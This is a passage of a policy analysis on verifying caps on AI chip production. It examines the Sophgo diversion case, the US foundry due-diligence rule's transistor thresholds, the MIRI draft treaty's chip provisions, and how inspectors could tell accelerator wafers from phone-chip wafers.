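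CSIS's sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million working 910Cs. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running a trained model but is unattractive for training.

TSMC acted within weeks of learning about the match, but it couldn't get the dies back. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of dies to last up to nine more months. On that estimate, the dies would have kept Ascend production going for up to 20 months after TSMC stopped deliveries.

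A reviewer who stopped the order at the mask stage would have prevented any of the dies from being made. If nobody had noticed the problem until the first dies were finished, TSMC would already have had about three months of further wafers in the factory, enough for half a million to a million more dies at the rates above. TSMC could still have scrapped those wafers before shipping them.

### How far the case applies to a cap

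This case most closely resembles an exemption based on the customer. The ban on Huawei named the company, so a supplier could get around it by selling to a firm that wasn't named. Vetting firms in advance would help, but CSIS warns that money might tempt even an approved designer to order chips for Huawei.

Patel and colleagues believe such orders continue, and that Huawei has had a data-centre CPU made on TSMC's 5-nanometre node. If they are right, this would be a much more direct example, because that node uses EUV scanners. They infer this mainly from the chip itself, and have not published an order or named the company that placed it.

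The case is much less useful for judging an exemption for phone chips. There is no evidence that Sophgo passed off an accelerator as a phone chip, and TSMC could hardly have believed that claim because the die was so large. It was harder to determine how powerful the AI chip was and who would receive it. Under a cap, similar confusion is more likely over chips for gaming, networking or PCs than over phone chips.

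Inspectors would face a harder problem if the manufacturer or its government wanted to cheat. TSMC had the true layout even if Sophgo lied about its purpose, but a dishonest factory could show inspectors the layout of a phone chip while printing something else. It could also falsify its other records to match, and a government could order its officials to support the story. The accelerators might go straight into government data centres, in which case no independent laboratory could buy one and open it.

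Inspectors would have some advantages that TechInsights lacked. A treaty could let them examine masks and take wafers from the line, and override the contracts that limit what a factory may analyse. A factory that secretly made accelerators on a phone line would also have to explain the missing phone chips, whereas TSMC could openly record Sophgo's wafers as an ordinary order.

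## The US rule that presumes an advanced chip is an AI chip until shown otherwise

TSMC had relied on Sophgo's own description of the chip it was ordering. In January 2025 the US government responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule (a foundry is a contract chipmaker). A foundry exporting a chip made on an advanced process must now presume that the chip is an AI chip for data centres unless it has specific evidence to the contrary.

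The US government already has a rule meant to let ordinary phone chips through while requiring a licence for AI chips. The rule controls who can receive AI chips, not how many a factory makes. It is therefore direct evidence about whether regulators can tell the two kinds of chip apart, but only an analogy for a cap.

### Which chips and companies the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, applied the presumption to logic chips (processors, not memory). It covers any logic chip that is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or that has non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. The presumption therefore covers every processor printed with an EUV scanner and many made without one, since TSMC was making such chips years before it used EUV.

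Foundries and the firms that package and test chips for them have to overcome the presumption, but a company exporting finished phones does not. BIS describes these foundries as making chips that another party designed. A company such as Intel, which designs and makes its own processors, therefore seems to fall outside this part of the rule, but an EUV cap would have to include it.

The legal definition of an AI chip depends on a performance score, which regulators calculate by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under limits set in 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre of die. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

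A foundry can't easily check that score, so BIS based the presumption on the process used, which the foundry knows, and the rough number of transistors in the finished product, which it can learn from the packaging firm. BIS had also concluded that its earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors combined with HBM, was too loose, because chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit.

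### How a foundry can overcome the presumption

The simplest way to overcome the presumption is for an approved designer to state that its chip is below the performance limit, which the foundry can accept. BIS named 33 approved designers when it issued the rule, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Sony and Intel. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company are also on the list, though their accelerators are far above the limit. Approval means that the US government trusts a company to classify its chips honestly, and it doesn't free those accelerators from export controls.

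A committee of US agencies decides which companies join the list. It considers a company's ownership, its export record, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo can't join, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

Other designers can be "authorized" without prior vetting if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in a country on either of two US lists of partners, and have no parent company in an embargoed country. They fill in a form for the foundry, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry then reports the designer, the products and the quantities to BIS every quarter. This automatic status was due to end in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of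 Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied for approval keep the status, and only for 180 days.

A foundry without a trusted customer can still overcome the presumption with an attestation that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can attest to this itself if it packages the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging firms, which include ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC, can package the chip and give the same attestation.

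The limit for packages without HBM will rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.) The limit for packages with HBM will stay at 30 billion. In 2026 the limit is the same for both, so a package with HBM can pass if its processor is small enough.

### Why it matters who packages the chip

BIS warns that a foundry selling a bare die can find that it falls just under the transistor limit and still be wrong about the product another company makes from it. A foundry that does the packaging itself knows what the package contains.

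Sophgo's order would have failed this test, so TSMC would have needed a licence to send the dies to China. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorized designer, and TSMC probably didn't package the dies. Even if it had, the dies would have had too many transistors. Each was about 666 square millimetres. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a common estimate for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, that is about 61 billion transistors, twice the limit.

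The package total presumably covers only logic dies. Phone makers often stack memory on top of the processor, and 12 gigabytes of memory contain about 100 billion transistors. If the total included memory, almost every new phone chip would exceed the limit.

### The limit applied to real chips

Apple, Xiaomi and Nvidia have published transistor counts for the chips below. The table shows only whether each chip meets the limit, regardless of who designed it.

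| Chip | Main use | Transistors, billions | 2026 limit | 2029 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone | 19 | Passes | Passes |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | Phone | 19 | Passes | Passes |
| Apple M4 | Tablet and laptop | 28 | Passes | Passes |
| Apple M3 Pro | Laptop | 37 | Fails | Passes |
| Apple M3 Max | Large laptop | 92 | Fails | Fails |
| Nvidia H100 | Data-centre accelerator | 80 | Fails | Fails |

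The H100 has about four times as many transistors as a phone chip, so a transistor count can tell them apart with plenty of room for error, but it can't separate large laptop chips from accelerators. The M3 Max has more transistors than the H100, but its performance score is well under 1,000 because Apple uses the transistors for graphics, general-purpose cores and on-chip memory instead of rows of multipliers. Big gaming graphics processors and server CPUs also exceed 30 billion transistors.

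In practice, the rule delays few of these products, because Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Intel are approved designers. The burden falls on less established companies. If a start-up outside the partner countries designed a chip like the M3 Max, its foundry would have to treat it as an AI chip.

The limit also lets some AI chips through. If the densest circuits on the H100's process fit 138 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 217 square millimetres. A die of that size with the H100's performance per square millimetre would score about 4,200, more than two and a half times the 1,600 at which a chip with that performance density legally counts as an AI chip. BIS considers it very unlikely that a product below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for the largest accelerators, which have several times as many transistors, but the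 legal definition also includes much smaller chips.

Measuring performance directly would avoid both errors. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does this for sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It allows licences for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and requires an independent US laboratory to test them. The conditions are also meant to stop these exports from taking foundry capacity needed for other advanced chips. But a laboratory needs a working chip, while a foundry can estimate the transistor count before it makes the first wafer.

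### Counting transistors by area

BIS defines a chip's "approximated transistor count" as the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre. A foundry can therefore apply the test without counting the transistors in a customer's design or opening a confidential design file. A customer can't lower the result by lying about what the circuits do, and an inspector could check it by measuring the die.

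But real chips are less dense than the process allows, because wiring, memory and connections to other chips take up space. Apple's M4 has 28 billion transistors on a die of roughly 165 square millimetres. Analysts estimate that N3E, the process Apple used, can fit about 216 million per square millimetre. The formula therefore gives almost 36 billion, so the M4 fails even though its actual count would pass. This error is on the side of caution, and a designer whose chip fails can still apply for approval or a licence, with some delay.

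Newer processes make the problem worse. The next table shows the largest total die area that stays within each limit, and the formula's transistor count for the typical 107-square-millimetre phone chip used in earlier sections. TechInsights estimated the N2 density.

| | N5 | N3E | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density, millions per mm² | 138 | 216 | 313 |
| Largest area at 30 billion, mm² | 217 | 139 | 96 |
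| Largest area at 35 billion, mm² | 254 | 162 | 112 |
| Largest area at 40 billion, mm² | 290 | 185 | 128 |
| Count for the phone chip, billions | 15 | 23 | 33 |

By this reading of the rule, an ordinary phone chip made on N2 is over the limit until January 2027, when the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors. The planned increases raise the limit by a third, to 40 billion, by 2029, whereas transistor density more than doubled from N5 to N2. If designers keep phone chips the same size, the next process after N2 could push them over the 2029 limit.

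BIS could raise the limit faster, but that would also benefit small accelerators. It guards against this by allowing the increase only for packages without HBM. This safeguard is weaker than it looked in January 2025, because Huawei now appears to make about half its accelerators without HBM.

### Designs in several pieces

The rule adds up the transistors on all the dies in a package, because a processor built from several small dies would escape a per-die limit. An accelerator with four 20-billion-transistor dies counts as having 80 billion transistors.

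The total covers only one package, but a data centre can connect many. About four of the 217-square-millimetre chips described above would match an H100's raw speed. They would make a worse system, because signals between packages are slower and use more power than signals within one, and the buyer would pay for more packaging and circuit boards. These drawbacks are the main argument for a per-package limit, but the argument is weaker for AI work that divides easily into small jobs, such as running many copies of a modest model.

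The most recent change to the rule was meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs to stay below the limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan, according to the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

### Reliance on trusted companies

Every way of overcoming the presumption depends on a company's statement. An approved designer reports the performance, and a foundry or packaging firm reports the transistor count. BIS argues that these companies have more to lose than a firm like Sophgo. They have long records and large businesses that depend on American technology, and BIS can remove them from the lists. Only a few foundries can make such chips, so the government has few reports to check.

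Authorized designers are the weakest part of this arrangement. Until the end of 2026, a new company in Taiwan or a partner country can get the status by filling in the form, before any government has examined it. If a front company lied about its owners, it would be up to the foundry to catch the lie. BIS could use the quarterly reports to spot an order that looks too big for the customer, as Sophgo's did, but a report can arrive months after the foundry has started making the wafers.

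### What is in force in December 2026

The presumption has legal force only if AI chips need a licence. When BIS wrote the rule, AI chips needed one for almost every destination under the AI Diffusion Rule, which had come out a day earlier (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*). But in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

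Politicians disagreed about how much the announcement had weakened the foundry rule. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July 2026 that the announcement had removed the licence requirement on which the rule relied. She argued that foundries could again supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August that the position was ambiguous but that many companies seemed to treat the requirement as still in force. He asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule still applied.

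BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They also need one to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operates.

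The presumption remains, but foundries have fewer ways to overcome it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the options now depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. It reports that if the designer is in a country for which a licence is required, a transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption, whoever packages the chip, and only approved or authorized status does.

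This change affects consumer chips such as Xiaomi's phone chip, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. At 109 square millimetres, the chip has about 24 billion transistors by the formula. Until November, TSMC could clear it by packaging it or sending it to an approved firm. Now Xiaomi can't use the transistor count, and as a Chinese company it can't become an approved designer. According to 이's account of the change, the chip is legally presumed to be a data-centre AI chip, and TSMC needs a licence to supply it. BIS could still grant one, but the rule no longer automatically exempts consumer chips from Chinese designers.

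Moolenaar had suggested a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries, but BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention one. Without it, a front company in a country that isn't on the list could perhaps receive dies without a licence if it hid its Chinese owner well enough. BIS answers that foundries must investigate direct and indirect ownership, and that it can add countries to the list. BIS could still revise the rule, and public comments are due by 19 January 2027.

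### Compliance, costs and diverted orders

Foundries seem to have followed the rule even while its legal basis was in doubt. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had complied since the rule took effect. He didn't describe any audit, and he had an interest in showing the rule was workable. The foundries' quarterly reports would be better evidence. Warren asked for them, along with the number of licences BIS had granted and refused.

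It is harder to tell whether the rule has stopped any diverted orders. Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found chips diverted because a foundry ignored the rule. Patel and colleagues suspect Huawei has had a server CPU made at TSMC through an intermediary. If they are right, and TSMC made the wafers after January 2025, somebody got past the rule. But a foundry could turn away a suspicious customer without outsiders hearing of it.

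The paperwork appears light. BIS estimated that extending the deadline for authorized designers would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of work, or about 19 hours each. The estimate leaves out larger possible burdens, such as delayed products, a forced change of packaging firm or lost customers. 이 reported that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count, and that there were worries that restricting it would hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

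### What a treaty could borrow

The presumption is the most useful part of the rule for a treaty. Because packaging comes months after exposure, a cap could count every EUV pass against the AI allowance at first, then remove it from the count when the factory shows the finished phone chips. If a wafer went missing, its passes would stay counted, and inspectors would not have to prove that it had become an accelerator.

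Negotiators would have to set the cap high enough to cover consumer chips whose scanner-hours have not yet been refunded. In the earlier illustration, factories spend 300,000 scanner-hours a year on consumer chips and 100,000 on accelerators. If four months pass between exposure and packaging, about 100,000 consumer hours are awaiting a refund at any time, as many as the annual limit for accelerators. A government that planned to cheat could use that extra room to print accelerators for several months before the missing phone chips revealed the violation.

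A treaty could also use the total die area in a package, which inspectors can measure without reading a design. Setting the limit in square millimetres for each process would work better than setting it in transistors, because a limit of 30 billion transistors becomes stricter for phone makers with every new node. Phone chips would easily stay under the area limit, but laptop chips, gaming processors and server CPUs would need to pass a performance test or count against the cap.

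The list of approved designers would not help identify consumer chips. It includes the companies that design most of the world's accelerators, because BIS checked whether designers were honest, not whether they made consumer products. The list of packaging firms is closer to what a treaty needs, but the US government chose the firms by itself and excluded every firm headquartered in China, including JCET, one of the world's largest. China would be very unlikely to accept that list, so the parties would have to accredit packaging firms jointly or put their own inspectors in the plants.

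TSMC follows the rule because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, and can cut off a company that disobeys. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this worldwide reach. The rule doesn't cover an accelerator that a factory in Arizona makes for an American data centre, because nobody exports it. A cap would have to count that chip too, and the United States would have to let others check.

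## A draft treaty that tracks AI chips and leaves other chips free

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule covers exports, and only one government enforces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published text to an international agreement that limits AI chips but spares phone chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in AI training), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. To enforce the ban, inspectors would monitor every group of AI chips with more computing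 power than 16 H100s.

The draft treaty tracks AI chips, lets the coalition limit how many its members make, and leaves most trade in other chips free within the coalition. It doesn't cap EUV scanners, but for a factory that makes both kinds of chip, it would work much like a cap with a consumer exemption. No government has adopted the draft, and its authors accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

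A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI. In the paper's version, an Executive Council that initially contains only the United States and China decides by consensus. The book's version instead has a 15-member council that settles most questions by majority.

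### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI, which covers chip production, the coalition's technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Monitoring would start when factories make the processor and the HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors couldn't track production at a site, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Monitoring would also cover factories "potentially producing" AI chips, which would presumably include any phone-chip factory with EUV scanners.

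The Executive Council may limit the number of AI chips made each year, but it doesn't have to. In the paper's version, both the United States and China must agree to a limit. The limit should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Its purpose is to prevent a breakout, in which a country stockpiles chips or factory capacity, leaves the agreement and rushes to build superintelligence. The draft gives no number or unit for the limit. If the council counted chips, designers could respond by making each one more powerful, so it would do better to count computing power, as the draft does for data centres.

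Members could freely trade other advanced chips and the equipment for making them among themselves, but would need authorisation to sell either to non-members. Article VI sets no limit on how many phone chips anyone makes.

*Article VIII* of the book's treaty could still affect phones. It restricts research into better ways of fabricating "AI-relevant chips" and allows the treaty's agency to control or ban that research. TSMC's next node after N2 would almost certainly serve both phones and AI, so the restriction would cover the research behind it. Factories could keep making phone chips in any quantity, but the chips might stop getting smaller and more efficient.

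Few proposals of this kind limit chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight and finds production caps in two, including the MIRI draft, and chip factory inspections in three others. (Barten also co-wrote the proposal to restrict ASML's sales.) By the paper's count, no proposal has both. That partly reflects how it labels the proposals, since it credits the MIRI draft with tracking production, but little published work explains how to enforce a cap inside a factory.

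### "Easily differentiated", but without a "bright line"

Scher and colleagues seem to contradict themselves on whether AI chips are easy to tell from other chips. In their notes on Article VI, they acknowledge that factories use some of the same processes for AI and smartphone chips, but write that "the chips themselves are easily differentiated". The notes to the book's treaty contain the same sentence. But in the paper's notes on definitions, they write that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips.

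Both statements are true if the first is about typical products. Apple rates the AI circuits of its A17 Pro phone chip at 35 trillion operations per second. Assuming these are 8-bit operations, the chip scores 280 on the US performance measure, compared with about 15,800 for an H100, so the two would fall into different categories under any reasonable definition.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming processor that TSMC makes on a version of N5, is much harder to classify. It scores about 5,300, a third of an H100, and uses ordinary graphics memory, but 48 of them have as much computing power as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but say that this describes current chips and that designs would change. Designs can change quickly, as Huawei's accelerator without HBM shows.

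The legal definition doesn't settle the borderline cases. Both the paper and *Article II* of the book's treaty define AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", but the definition also includes graphics processors, neural processors and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Phone chips contain both a graphics processor and a neural processor. If these chips counted as AI chips, about 900 iPhones in one stockroom would exceed the limit of 16 H100s, because the draft treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if they aren't connected. The paper also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which 160 phones with 8 gigabytes each would reach. The draft plainly isn't meant to restrict phones this way, and it leaves the precise definition to an annex.

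They mainly propose measuring the whole cluster instead of classifying each chip. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips that can train or run AI and is powerful enough. This works reasonably well in a data centre, where inspectors can see how many chips the owner has installed. It doesn't work in a factory, because a gaming processor on a wafer doesn't yet belong to any cluster. The factory's inspectors would have to decide whether it counts against the production limit before anyone knew whether the buyer would install one or 10,000. So Article VI needs the dividing line that the authors say doesn't exist, or at least an agreed convention, such as counting every borderline chip as an AI chip.

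### A scanner bought for phone chips

Suppose the Netherlands and South Korea have both joined the agreement, and ASML sells Samsung an EUV scanner for a South Korean line that will print only phone chips. If the scanner counts as AI chip manufacturing equipment, the sale needs the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block it. If it counts as non-AI equipment, Article VI doesn't restrict the sale.

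The draft defines the first category as "equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and includes lithography. Because a new scanner hasn't fabricated anything yet, "used" could refer to the buyer's plans for that machine or to what other machines of the same type do.

If the buyer's plans determine whether a sale is restricted, Samsung can buy the scanner freely. A year later it could load a mask for an AI accelerator without selling or transferring anything, and Article VI does not require approval for a change of use. The coalition would have to rely on production monitoring to detect the switch.

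If the need for approval depends on the type of machine, every EUV scanner needs it, and so do most other tools in an advanced factory, because the definition also lists deposition and etching machines. The freedom to trade non-AI equipment would then cover very little of the equipment used to make advanced chips, and the United States or China could veto a new phone-chip factory in any member country. Under majority voting, as in the book's version, neither country could block the factory alone.

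The authors' reasoning supports the broader reading. They are stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave, and a phone-chip line would give it much the same head start as an AI-chip line. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with future verification, whatever chips the equipment would make.

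As a compromise, the council could approve scanners for phone-chip production lines if the owner registers them, counts their passes and gives inspectors the mask records. The draft requires the council to weigh the risk of diversion but doesn't mention conditions like these.

Taiwan is a separate problem because it makes most of the chips but couldn't easily join a treaty with China. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell equipment to non-members, which could cut TSMC off from scanners for phone chips too. Scher and colleagues suggest a formal arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

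### Checking the design, the wafers and the tests

If negotiators exempted phone chips, inspectors could check for accelerators at several points between the design and the final sale.

The design file and the masks give the earliest warning, probably a month or two before production, but they also expose almost everything the designer wants to keep secret. Inspectors might need only a blurred picture of the mask, taken with a camera too coarse to show any circuits. An EUV mask carries its pattern at four times the size it has on the wafer, so a typical phone chip takes up 52 by 33 millimetres of the mask, and a full-size accelerator die takes up to 104 by 132. Even a blurred picture could show whether the mask holds eight identical rectangles or one large one.

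That check would miss an accelerator split into phone-sized dies, and a dishonest factory could show inspectors one mask and print with another. To catch a swapped mask, inspectors would have to compare the masks with the wafers. Comparing die sizes would be much easier than comparing layouts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic comparison of a scanned chip layout with its declared design as an unsolved research problem.

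Inspectors can count wafer starts on the day they happen. This gives a total that all later records must match, though it doesn't show what product is being made. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies, watching purchases of materials, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. Wasil and colleagues suggest a rough check that estimates the factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. These methods mainly expose production volumes, which are commercially sensitive but much less so than chip designs. They fail if the factory brings in unrecorded wafers or reports good ones as scrap, so inspectors would also have to see the scrap.

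The grid of dies is visible on a wafer within days of the first exposures. Wasil and colleagues propose examining a sample of chips midway through production, and a random sample can be small. If 1% of wafers carry accelerators, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.95. If 5% do, 59 wafers give the same chance. For comparison, phone chips take about 36,000 N3 wafers a month.

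But wafers move in lots of 25, and one diverted lot among 1,440 is much harder to find. An inspector who looked at one wafer from each of 300 lots would have only a 21% chance of sampling the diverted lot. A half-finished wafer can also reveal how the factory runs its process, so the owner would want inspectors to examine it on site and leave it there. The factory could defeat the sampling by keeping some lots off its books, so sampling works only alongside a reliable count of wafer starts.

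The electrical test comes three or four months after the wafer start. It shows how many dies each wafer has and, if inspectors can see the test program, roughly what the chip does. It also shows the share of dies that work, which is one of a chipmaker's most closely guarded figures. A factory could send wafers elsewhere for testing or falsify the results. Skipping the test would be expensive. If 44% of large dies work, both dies in an untested two-die package will work only 19% of the time (0.44²), and the HBM in the other packages would be wasted. Spare circuits would improve those odds, but anyone secretly making accelerators would still want to test the dies somewhere.

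### Checking the packaging, the memory and the sale

Packaging gives the clearest evidence because an inspector can see the processor dies next to the HBM, about four to six months after the wafer start. Inspection there reveals package designs and customers' volumes, though usually not the circuits. Sources disagree on how many plants inspectors would have to visit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the factories that make them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. Both can be right, because the 90% excludes ordinary packaging, which many firms do. TSMC's share may fall, because Intel, ASE and Amkor are already taking on advanced packaging.

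HBM deliveries are a useful check because inspectors don't need to find the diverted wafers. A Rubin uses eight stacks of HBM, so 50,000 secret Rubins would need 400,000 stacks that no declared accelerator contains. Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only producers, but China is developing its own supply and Huawei has bought large stocks. Inspectors could see the evidence before the processor wafers are finished if the buyer orders early, but they might see none if it already has the memory. They would see who buys HBM and how much, but would learn little about the buyer's or supplier's technology.

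Inspectors could also check the finished products. Anyone can buy a phone and open it, so this check reveals no new secrets about phones, and the number of phones sold should roughly match the number of chips. But the check comes half a year or more after the wafer start, and unsold stock and defective chips could make the two numbers differ by a lot. It would also miss accelerators that never reach the market. Existing export controls have a similar weakness, because they depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they provide no way to verify this.

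### Wafers in storage

A country could avoid all the later checks by finishing accelerator wafers and storing them unpackaged. Chipmakers already store dies for ordinary commercial reasons, and finished wafers last for years in dry nitrogen.

The wafers also take up little space. A carrier with 25 wafers occupies about 0.05 cubic metres, so 10,000 wafers need about 20 cubic metres, less than a standard 20-foot shipping container. At the SemiAnalysis estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, they would make 64,000 Rubins. A country that left the agreement with these wafers would only need to package and test them, which could take weeks, compared with about half a year if it started from blank wafers. It would need the HBM and packaging lines, but both could have been in lawful use before it left.

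Under Article VI, tracking starts with fabrication, so inspectors should follow each AI chip while it is still part of a wafer. But the annual limit applies to AI chip production, and the draft doesn't define when production is complete. If production is complete only when a chip is packaged, a country could store any number of accelerator wafers without reaching the limit. Negotiators could avoid this by counting each wafer when the scanner exposes it.

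Shavit proposes a chain of custody, in which every firm that handles wafers or dies must account for them until the chip reaches its registered owner. If any go missing, the firm that held them last is responsible. If consumer chips were exempt from the cap, the chain would have to cover phone wafers too, since diverted accelerator wafers would be labeled as phone wafers. Inspectors could quickly check the wafers in each store by opening a few carriers at random, but they would have to know where the stores were.

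### Accelerators without HBM

An accelerator without HBM would still have matrix-multiplication circuits visible in its layout, and a performance test of the finished chip would measure its computing power. A definition based on computing power per die would therefore stay useful for longer than one based on memory.

How much these chips matter depends on what the agreement is meant to stop. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list Groq's chips among those designed to run trained models, and think some chips of this kind may be too inflexible for training. Those inflexible chips might do little to undermine an agreement that limits only training. But Scher and Thiergart expect many chips designed to run models to be adaptable, and mention that someone has used one of them, Amazon's Inferentia, for training. A cap intended to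 limit all AI use would have to count these chips whether or not they can be used for training.

The book's treaty also restricts research into "more performant or more efficient AI chips". That would slow the development of new accelerators, but an accelerator redesigned to avoid detection might well be worse than existing ones, in which case the restriction, read literally, wouldn't cover it.

### How far anyone has tried these methods

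Nobody appears to have used these methods to tell phone wafers from accelerator wafers under a treaty. The verification papers mostly adapt methods from other fields, including inspections of chemical and nuclear plants, or estimate how hard a new method would be.

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories, using cameras, stock audits and staff interviews, as highly feasible within a year. They also want inspectors to review chip designs and then check that a few randomly selected chips match them. A small team of experts from each country could do this under strict security. But they warn that the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research first. Baker's 2023 paper describes at least five layers of checks against hidden AI chips, to show that such a system is possible rather than to recommend it.

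These papers mainly cover counting AI chips or checking how people use them. Exempting phone chips poses a different problem, because inspectors have to show that a much larger number of other wafers contain no accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors and CPUs out of their analysis.

Staff may be the most immediately useful source of evidence. A diversion would need production planners, mask engineers and chip testers, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A government that hid the work inside a military programme could choose them carefully.

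### A diversion, worked through

The number of accelerators a diversion produces is the number of exempt wafers per month multiplied by the share diverted, the months before detection and the accelerators per wafer. The table uses the roughly 36,000 phone wafers made on N3 each month and an assumed 10 accelerators per wafer, which is between the estimates of 6.4 for Rubin and 13.7 for Google's TPU v7.

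Suppose the council caps accelerators at 4 million a year, about enough to replace the world's existing frontier AI chips if each lasts five years. Koopmanschap and Barten report about 20.2 million of these chips. The percentages show the diverted accelerators as a share of the cap.

| Months before detection | 1% diverted | 5% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 (0.1%) | 18,000 (0.5%) | 90,000 (2%) |
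| 3 | 10,800 (0.3%) | 54,000 (1.4%) | 270,000 (7%) |
| 6 | 21,600 (0.5%) | 108,000 (3%) | 540,000 (14%) |
| 12 | 43,200 (1%) | 216,000 (5%) | 1,080,000 (27%) |

The result is proportional to the share and the delay, so a factory gains as much from diverting 5% for a year as 20% for three months. The slower diversion is easier to pass off as a fall in yield. A tighter cap makes the same diversion more serious. If the council allowed only 400,000 accelerators a year, every percentage in the table would be ten times higher, and diverting 5% for a year would exceed the cap by more than half.

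The table assumes that every diverted wafer becomes useful, but wafers spend about three months in the factory. If inspectors discover the diversion within that time and can seize unfinished wafers, the country gains nothing. If they discover it after a year, they can still stop the last three months' wafers, which reduces 216,000 accelerators to 162,000. Checks on masks and sampled wafers therefore have an advantage over checks on packaging and sales, because they can detect diversion before the wafers are finished. That advantage disappears if the government expels the inspectors and finishes the wafers.

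Stored wafers make the delay much longer. If inspectors check only at packaging, a country could divert 5% of its wafers for five years and stockpile 108,000, enough for more than a million accelerators.

Even the smallest figures in the table are large compared with the draft's other limits. Nvidia rates a Rubin at about four times the speed of an H100 on 16-bit arithmetic. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, one wafer has the computing power of about 26 H100s, more than the 16 that the draft allows anyone to keep unmonitored. A lot of 25 wafers would make 160 Rubins, which could complete the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks at half their rated speed.

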